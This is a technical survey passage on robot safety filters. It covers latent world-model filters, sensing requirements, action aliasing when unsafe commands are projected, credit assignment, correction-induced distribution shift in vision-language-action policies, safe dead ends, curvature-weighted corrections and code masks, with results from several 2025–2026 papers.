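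In the first task, an arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the wax was not allowed to exceed 72°C. The policy left the pan there, so the filter had to lift it in time. A filter with an infrared camera did this in all 20 trials, while one with only a color camera failed to lift the pan in 85 percent of trials. The usual accuracy score would not have revealed the problem. A simple classifier labeled 87 percent of the color images correctly, but mostly because the majority were safe. The researchers estimated that the color images removed only 22 percent of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, compared with 80 percent for infrared.

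The remedy was to use the infrared camera only during training. The world model still received only color images, but it was also trained to predict the infrared images. The resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. However, the color images contained no more information about temperature than before, so the filter intervened at widely varying temperatures, often too early. It had apparently learned that lifting the pan helps, but it could not detect when lifting was necessary.

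The second task was to tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A camera shows a spill only once it has happened. The researchers let the arm tilt a full bottle 50 times without intervening. The camera-only model had put the probability of a spill below 20 percent for more than half of the action chunks that caused one. A model that also received data from a touch sensor on the finger made this mistake only once.

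Kim and colleagues then used the recorded spills to recalibrate both filters, aiming for each to miss about 12 percent of spills. The touch-sensing filter could do this by blocking motions with a predicted spill probability of 24 percent or more, while the camera-only filter had to block those at 2 percent or more. With a full bottle, each filter let the robot spill in 14 percent of 50 trials. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the touch-sensing filter allowed the motion in 60 percent of trials and the camera-only filter in 18 percent. Calibration made the camera-only filter about as safe as the other, but it then blocked most of the harmless motions.

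### Hazards the encoder discards

The latent state can also lack information that is in the image. A world model learns to predict what comes next, and its encoder may drop details that contribute little to the prediction. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, demonstrated this with a simulated ball in a maze that contained one movable block. They created 600 pairs of scenes. The scenes in each pair differed only in the position of the block, which made the same action dangerous in one and safe in the other.

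A filter that used the world model's latent state did not distinguish the scenes in any pair, even though the block was visible in every image. The researchers compared it with a design that added safety labels to the world model's training and one that gave the filter a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. They calibrated all three filters to accept about 2 percent of dangerous actions.

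| Source of the filter's latent state | Scene pairs told apart | Safe actions refused | Dangers from the block accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 10% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 86% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The planner reached 72 percent of its goals both with the separate-encoder filter and with no filter. However, the ball touched a wall in 6 percent of episodes with this filter, more often than with the other filters.

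A single calibrated error rate can be low even when a filter misses many dangers of one kind. The first filter missed about 2 percent of all dangers, as it was calibrated to do, but it missed 15 percent of those caused by the block. Most dangers came from walls, which the filter handled well because they never moved. A household robot could likewise pass its calibration test by detecting common accidents while missing nearly all accidents of a rare kind.

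### Planning for a bad outcome

When a robot can't observe a property that affects safety, it can act as if that property had an unfavorable value. Seo and Bajcsy (2026) studied hidden weight and friction in *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models*. For example, a fried egg may slide off a spatula or flip over, depending on how oily the spatula is. A standard Latent Safety Filter averages over the possible next states, so a likely good outcome can outweigh a bad one. Their method, LUCID, trains a second network to push each prediction toward the worst plausible outcome, and the robot learns commands that remain safe even in that case.

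In a simulated task, an arm had to slide one block off another without knowing the friction. It failed in 54 percent of runs both with no filter and with the standard filter, and in 19 percent with LUCID. When Seo and Bajcsy loosened the definition of "plausible" so that predicted states no longer had to resemble the training data, the second network could predict a failure for any command, and the arm never completed the task. With real eggs and a spatula whose surface varied, LUCID reduced the failure rate from 44 to 13 percent.

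The world model can also be wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, compare each prediction with the latent state that the encoder infers from the next image. Their filter checks a range of states around the prediction, which widens as recent errors grow, and uses the lowest safety value in that range. They tested it on a real arm that tossed a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can, replaying throws that would have missed. When the camera images arrived ten steps late, their filter rescued twice as many throws as the best of three earlier filters. One of those earlier filters looks for disagreement among several predictors, which didn't help because the predictors made the same error. Cao and Bansal note that their method only reacts to errors and gives no formal guarantee of safety.

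### What the robot has to sense

Neither layer can tell a harmful motion from a harmless one if the difference depends on something the robot hasn't sensed, such as whether the bottle of rice is full. Let o now stand for everything the robot has sensed so far, including earlier images and joint readings. A command filter decides from o and the command u, and a mask decides from o and the code z. If a full and an empty bottle produce the same o, both layers must treat the bottles alike. The decoder doesn't help, because it also receives at most o and so returns the same command for both bottles. Each layer must therefore either permit the spill or forbid the harmless motion. The camera-only filter treated the bottles almost alike, permitting the motion for 14 percent of full ones and 18 percent of empty ones.

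To enforce a rule about outcomes without refusing harmless actions, the robot therefore has to sense whatever determines whether an action causes harm, such as the grip on the bag, the heat of the wax or the contents of the bottle. It has to sense this while a safe command is still available, because by the time rice is visible on the plate, the rule has already been broken. The encoder must also preserve this information, which a designer can test with pairs of scenes like those in the maze.

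Whoever labels the training data must be able to recognize the harm, though not necessarily with the sensors the robot uses later, as in the infrared camera example. The robot can sometimes get the missing information by acting. If it lifted the bottle slightly before tilting it, it might be able to tell from the load on its joints whether the bottle held rice.

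## What happens to a policy when its commands are corrected?

Suppose the gripper is at 8 cm and must not go past 9 cm. Code A decodes to a safe move of +1 cm. Code B decodes to +3 cm, which a filter replaces with the nearest safe command, +1 cm. The gripper stops at 9 cm and earns the same reward with either code, so a learning algorithm gets no evidence that A is better. The filter turns many unsafe proposals into the same command, so the outcome no longer depends on how unsafe the proposal was. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*.

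As long as the filter works, a tie between commands A and B does no harm unless a third command is better than both.

### Where the gradient disappears

Suppose a policy outputs displacements directly, and the gripper ought to stop at 8.5 cm, so the best command at 8 cm is +0.5. Let the value of executing u be

q(u) = −(u − 0.5)².

Without a filter, the slope of q at a proposal of +3 is −5, so training lowers the proposal. With the filter, every proposal above +1 becomes the command +1 and has the value q(1) = −0.25. The slope at +3 is then zero, so training leaves the proposal unchanged, and the gripper keeps moving to 9 cm although a better safe command exists.

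When actions have more than one dimension, projection may remove only part of the information. If the gripper can also move sideways and only its forward motion is limited, a proposal of (3, 1) becomes (1, 1). The learner can still find out whether a different sideways motion would be better, but not whether a smaller forward motion would be. Where two limits meet in a corner, projection sends a wedge of proposals to the corner point, and the learner can't find out whether changing either motion would help.

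Replacing the proposed action discards even more information. Goodall and Belardinelli (*RECREG*, 2026) train a backup policy to minimize the chance of ever violating a rule, and let it act whenever the estimated risk of the proposed action exceeds a budget. The backup action depends only on the state, so all rejected proposals in a state have the same consequences. They adapt the main policy's value update to account for these replacements and prove convergence for problems with finitely many states and actions.

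### Safeguarding the environment or the policy

Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways to train with a projecting filter. One treats the filter as part of the environment, so the learning algorithm needs no change. A critic (a network that estimates the total future reward after a command) learns the value of the command the policy proposes. In the example, the critic's estimate should become flat above +1.

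The other design makes the filter the last layer of the policy. The critic then learns only about executed commands, and training passes the gradient back through the filter. With û for the corrected command, the chain rule gives

dq/du = (dq/dû) · (dû/du).

For a proposal of +3, the corrected command is +1. The critic's slope at +1 is −1, which correctly indicates that a smaller command is better. But a small change in the proposal does not change the corrected command, so dû/du is zero, and so is its product with the critic's slope.

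Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the filter is in the environment or inside the policy. For algorithms such as A2C, which samples commands at random and estimates only the value of each state, the training updates are also the same. The updates differ for algorithms such as TD3, whose policy returns one command per state. If the filter is inside the policy, the policy's gradient is exactly zero in any direction where changing the command doesn't change the corrected action. If the filter is in the environment, the gradient comes from a critic network fitted to data, which is rarely perfectly flat, so its errors can leave enough slope to move the policy. Aliasing, where different commands are corrected to the same action, should therefore do more damage when the filter is inside the policy.

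### Penalizing the size of the correction

The usual remedy for a filter in the environment is to subtract a penalty from the reward,

w · ‖u − û‖²,

where w is a weight. At 8 cm with w = 0.5, code B now costs 0.5 · 2² = 2 and code A costs nothing, which breaks the tie. Because the penalty is part of the reward, the critic also learns which commands lead to more corrections later.

A reward penalty cannot help when the filter is inside the policy, because the filter's zero derivative cancels the penalty's gradient too. Developers instead add the squared correction directly to the policy's training loss. This pulls a proposal of +3 back toward +1, but the pull weakens as the proposal approaches the limit, so the policy may settle there and never reach +0.5. Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that estimates the total future penalty from the uncorrected proposal. Its gradient does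 not pass through the filter and can move the policy into the interior of the safe set.

They tested these variants on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, holding a quadrotor in place, steering a point around obstacles, and running a building's heat pump and battery. The table gives average returns with TD3, where higher is better. For each remedy, it shows the return at the best of four weights.

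| Task | Filter in environment | … with reward penalty | Filter in policy | … with loss on correction | … with penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Building | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, the filter inside the policy did clearly worse on three of the four tasks, partly because several training runs never converged. With a remedy, it did as well or better. The comparison somewhat favors the remedies, because their best weight was chosen after seeing the results, while the plain versions had nothing to tune. Training through the filter also took about 4 to 12 times as long.

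The loss on the correction worked best in the obstacle task, where the best safe command usually lies on the limit. The penalty critic did better on the other three tasks.

A2C was also affected. Its average return on the pendulum was −177 without a remedy, −25 with the best reward penalty and −7 with the loss on the correction.

The penalty weight must be chosen carefully. In the building task, a weight of 1 eliminated every intervention but lowered the return from −16.1 to −23.1, presumably because the policy stayed further from the limits than necessary. In the obstacle task, a weight of 2 lowered the return from −34.2 to −48.1, and the filter intervened more often than it did without a penalty.

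### Which action gets the credit?

A learner stores each experience as a state, an action, a reward and the next state. After a correction, the stored action can be the one the policy proposed or the one the robot executed. Krasowski and colleagues describe four options.

If the learner stores the proposal, B gets the credit for stopping at 9 cm. This is accurate as long as the filter stays in place, but it produces the tie between A and B. Storing the proposal with a penalty breaks the tie. Storing the executed command credits +1 with its own result. But the learner then gets no data about +3 and has to extrapolate its value, and the policy may keep proposing +3 if that estimate is too high. The fourth option is to store both the executed command with its reward and the proposal with a penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises training the critic on the executed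 action, not only on the unsafe proposal.

Whether to store the policy's original command or the corrected one that was executed also depends on the algorithm. Some algorithms assume that every stored action came from the current policy, which is not true of a corrected command. Others can learn from any action, so executed commands suit them better.

Krasowski and colleagues' quadrotor agents did best with the penalty. Storing the executed command, either alone or with the penalized proposal, helped only when commands were corrected by projection, and it worsened results when they were corrected by replacement.

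When the policy chooses codes, the executed command may not match any code. At 8 cm, the corrected command +1 is what A decodes to, so the learner could credit A. At 7 cm, the filter cuts B's +3 to +2, which none of the four codes produces. If the learner credited A, the nearest code, it would learn that A reaches 9 cm from 7 cm, when A reaches only 8.5 cm.

Several continuous codes can decode to the same command. The decoder u = 4 − z² from the earlier example returns +2 for both z = 1.41 and z = −1.41, and averaging the two would again give the unsafe code 0. An invertible decoder like SAFER's avoids this ambiguity, but the recovered code may lie outside the box that the policy is confined to. Recovery is even harder with chunks, because a filter may change three commands out of ten, and probably no code decodes to that mixture of original and changed commands.

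Storing the proposed code, with or without a penalty, avoids the problem because it never requires translating a command back into a code. Another solution is to let the critic judge commands and to compute the value of a code by running it forward through the decoder D and the filter M:

value of z in state s = Q(s, M(s, D(s, z))).

At 7 cm, A then gets the value of +1.5 and B the value of +2. At 8 cm they tie, which is correct with the filter in place, and a small penalty can break the tie. With a few discrete codes, the robot can compute all the values and needs no gradient. With continuous codes, the gradient has to pass through both the filter and the decoder, and the decoder's gradient can also be zero, as it is for 4 − z² at z = 0. Markgraf's and Krasowski's groups both tested policies that output commands directly, so their results don't show how well any of these options works with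 learned codes.

### Corrections that lead to unfamiliar situations

A policy that only imitates demonstrations does not learn from rewards, so aliasing cannot mislead it. A correction can still make it fail by moving the robot somewhere no demonstration covered. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Intervention-Robust VLA* on a physical arm that had to put a sponge into a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle on the direct path in every run.

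The researchers fine-tuned two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, on 200 demonstrations per task. In the ordinary demonstrations, obstacles were present but did not block the robot's path. At run time, a barrier filter kept the robot's hand away from the obstacle. Their remedy, InteR-VLA, leaves the filter unchanged and replaces 150 of the demonstrations with more varied ones. In one version, the new demonstrations have no obstacles but follow curved paths or paths offset to the left or right. In the other, an obstacle is in the way, and the robot goes over it or around it on either side.

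Each percentage in the table comes from 20 runs. The robot hit the obstacle in every unfiltered run, including those in which it completed the task, and in none of the filtered runs.

| Model and task | Completed, no filter | Completed with filter, ordinary data | … varied paths | … avoidance data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 30% | 5% | 65% | 75% |
| π0.5, drawer | 45% | 5% | 75% | 90% |
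| GR00T N1.5, sponge | 35% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| GR00T N1.5, drawer | 70% | 40% | 70% | 90% |

With ordinary demonstrations, the filter nearly eliminated π0.5's ability to do either task. The loss was smaller for GR00T N1.5, which had no loss on the sponge task. Other filters on pretrained policies, such as Agarwal's, reduced success much less. The blocked path probably explains much of the difference, because a small correction is not enough when the robot has to find another way around.

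The benefit seems to come from variety rather than from practice with a particular obstacle. Both kinds of varied data also helped with obstacles of a new size, type or position. With the total number of demonstrations held fixed, success on the sponge task rose as the data included more ways around the obstacle. Varied data from one task also helped with the other. When Huang and colleagues trained π0.5 on 100 avoidance demonstrations with the sponge and 100 ordinary ones with the drawer, it closed the drawer safely in 65 percent of runs, compared with 5 percent when trained on ordinary data alone.

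π0.5 still needed the filter after training on varied demonstrations. With the filter off, it completed only 80 percent of sponge runs without a collision after training on varied paths, and 65 percent after training on avoidance. With unfamiliar obstacles, these rates fell to 50 and 35 percent.

Huang and colleagues also prove that mixing in the new demonstrations brings the training data closer to deployment if the states in them are closer than those in the old demonstrations to the states the filtered robot will visit. This follows almost immediately from the premise. The proof also treats the states visited under the filter as fixed, but retraining the policy changes the actions it proposes, and therefore where the corrections take the robot.

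An alternative is to slow or stop the robot along its planned path, so that it stays in familiar states. As Huang and colleagues point out, this fails when the robot must leave the path to finish.

### Safe commands that lead nowhere

A filter guarantees that the robot stays safe, but not that it completes the task. If the gripper has to press a switch behind the glass, it can stay at 9 cm indefinitely without breaking any rule. Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) call this a safe dead end in *A Safe Action Is Not Enough*. The next action passes the safety check, but after it the policy has no chance of finishing the task safely. Whether a situation is a dead end depends on the policy, because a different controller might still be able to finish safely.

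Their proposal, Feasible-Future Decoding, reweights the policy's options by what they leave possible. In its simplest form, with the reward and cost terms left out,

new probability of u ∝ π(u | s) · P(the policy finishes safely | s, u).

Suppose the policy gives one safe action a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, but finishes safely 10 percent of the time after the first and 60 percent after the second. Multiplying each action's probability by its chance of a safe finish gives 0.07 and 0.18, so after rescaling, the robot chooses the second action 72 percent of the time. A check on only the next step would leave the original probabilities unchanged, since both actions pass it.

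Estimating the chance of finishing would require simulating many futures for every option, so the practical version, VICS-G, substitutes a rough score based on recent history. VICS-G needs no retraining and normally leaves the policy's choice unchanged. When the choice repeats an action that recently failed or led to a collision, for example, VICS-G ranks that choice and up to 12 of the policy's most likely actions by the policy's preference, the predicted safety of the next step, and the history-based score.

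Nguyen and colleagues tested VICS-G on simulated household robots that had to find, pick up or fetch objects, using two versions of the policy for each task. They compared it with RCD, which ranks actions only by the policy's preference and the predicted safety of the next step. Across the six settings, RCD reduced the average safety cost by 36 to 88 percent, but task success fell by 3.5 to 20.3 percentage points. VICS-G reduced the cost less, by 2 to 58 percent, but success was never more than 2.5 points below the original policy's. When the safety-trained policy fetched objects, success was 57 percent with no intervention, 37 percent with RCD and 56 percent with VICS-G. RCD's episodes were also 4 to 38 steps shorter on average, so part of its lower cost came from ending sooner.

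The score for future completion explains only part of VICS-G's results. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, adding the score lowered the average cost in four of six settings, but in another it raised the cost and reduced success by 3 points. Looking ahead in a simulator before one early decision raised the share of fetching episodes completed with no safety cost from 27.9 to 30.2 percent, or about four more episodes out of 172. The experiments show only modest gains from acting on the argument about dead ends, though the argument is sound regardless. VICS-G also gives no safety guarantee, and it never examines a dead end that its trigger fails to flag.

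A policy may also need to know when the robot did not carry out its last command as intended. On the fetching task, Nguyen and colleagues randomly altered the size of each movement and gave VICS-G a record of the commanded and actual movements. The average cost was 9.7 percent lower than without the record, but the difference could have been due to chance. A safety filter could provide the same kind of record after each correction.

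### Choosing a less costly correction

Projection picks the safe command closest to the proposal, but an equally large change can matter more in one direction than in another. Lin and Xu (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, measure distance by how much value a change is likely to lose. Their filter returns the safe command û that minimizes

(û − u)ᵀ W (û − u), where W = −∇²Q(s, u).

The matrix W contains the second derivatives of the value function at the proposed command, with the sign reversed. It is large in directions where the value falls off steeply.

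Suppose the commands to two motors may add up to at most 2, and the policy proposes (2, 2). Reducing the first command by a and the second by b lowers the value by (9a² + b²)/2. Ordinary projection subtracts 1 from each command, which lowers the value by 5. The weighted filter subtracts 0.2 from the first and 1.8 from the second, which lowers it by only 1.8. The two results are equally safe because the weighting only affects which permitted command the filter picks. On the one-dimensional gripper, the weighting has no effect because the nearest safe command to +3 is the same under any weight.

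If the value function is exactly quadratic in the command and the policy's proposed command maximizes it, the weighted filter finds the best safe command. Otherwise, Lin and Xu give a bound on the loss that grows with the cube of the correction's size, so the guarantee is weakest for large corrections, such as the detours around Huang and colleagues' obstacles.

In a simulation of a quadrotor flying past obstacles, the weighted filter followed the planned path more closely than ordinary projection and took about as long to compute. The simulation allowed small violations of the barrier rule, so it did not test strict safety. The filter's performance depends on an accurate value function. Lin and Xu learn theirs from flights under the original controller and assume that every later command can be chosen freely, which leaves out the performance lost to future corrections. Many proposals still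 lead to the same weighted correction, so aliasing remains.

### What code masks avoid, and what they cost

At 8 cm, a mask computed for the current state leaves the policy A, C and D, and nothing alters the decoded command afterwards. The proposed and the executed action are then the same, so the question of which one to credit does not arise, as Krasowski and colleagues note for discrete masks in general. No banned code shares an outcome with a permitted one, and the learner needs no penalty to separate them. (C and D still tie at 8 cm, but only because both decode to −2.)

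Masks can still take a pretrained policy into unfamiliar situations. Suppose that at 7 cm a policy chooses B with 90 percent probability, C with 6 percent and A with 4 percent. A projecting filter usually moves the gripper forward 2 cm. Masking B raises the probability of C, which retreats the gripper, to 60 percent, because the policy slightly prefers C to A. That preference hardly mattered when B was available.

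If the policy ranks B first and C second everywhere, and always takes the highest-ranked code that remains, the gripper cycles through 7, 5, 8, 6 and 9 cm. Every step is safe, and the decoder produces every command as usual, but the gripper never settles. With a projecting filter, the same policy would move to 9 cm and stay there. Retraining with the mask in place could teach the policy to prefer A at 7 cm, just as varied demonstrations taught Huang and colleagues' robots to continue after a detour.

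Masks also make some errors harder to notice. A filter leaves a record of the unsafe commands that the policy proposed, and engineers can watch for a rise in interventions as a sign that something has changed. A masked policy proposes only permitted codes, so it leaves no such record unless the software logs the probabilities before masking. If the mask bans a harmless code by mistake, the policy never tries it, and training produces no data that could reveal the error. If the mask permits B at 7 cm by mistake and no filter follows, the gripper executes the full +3 and hits the glass.
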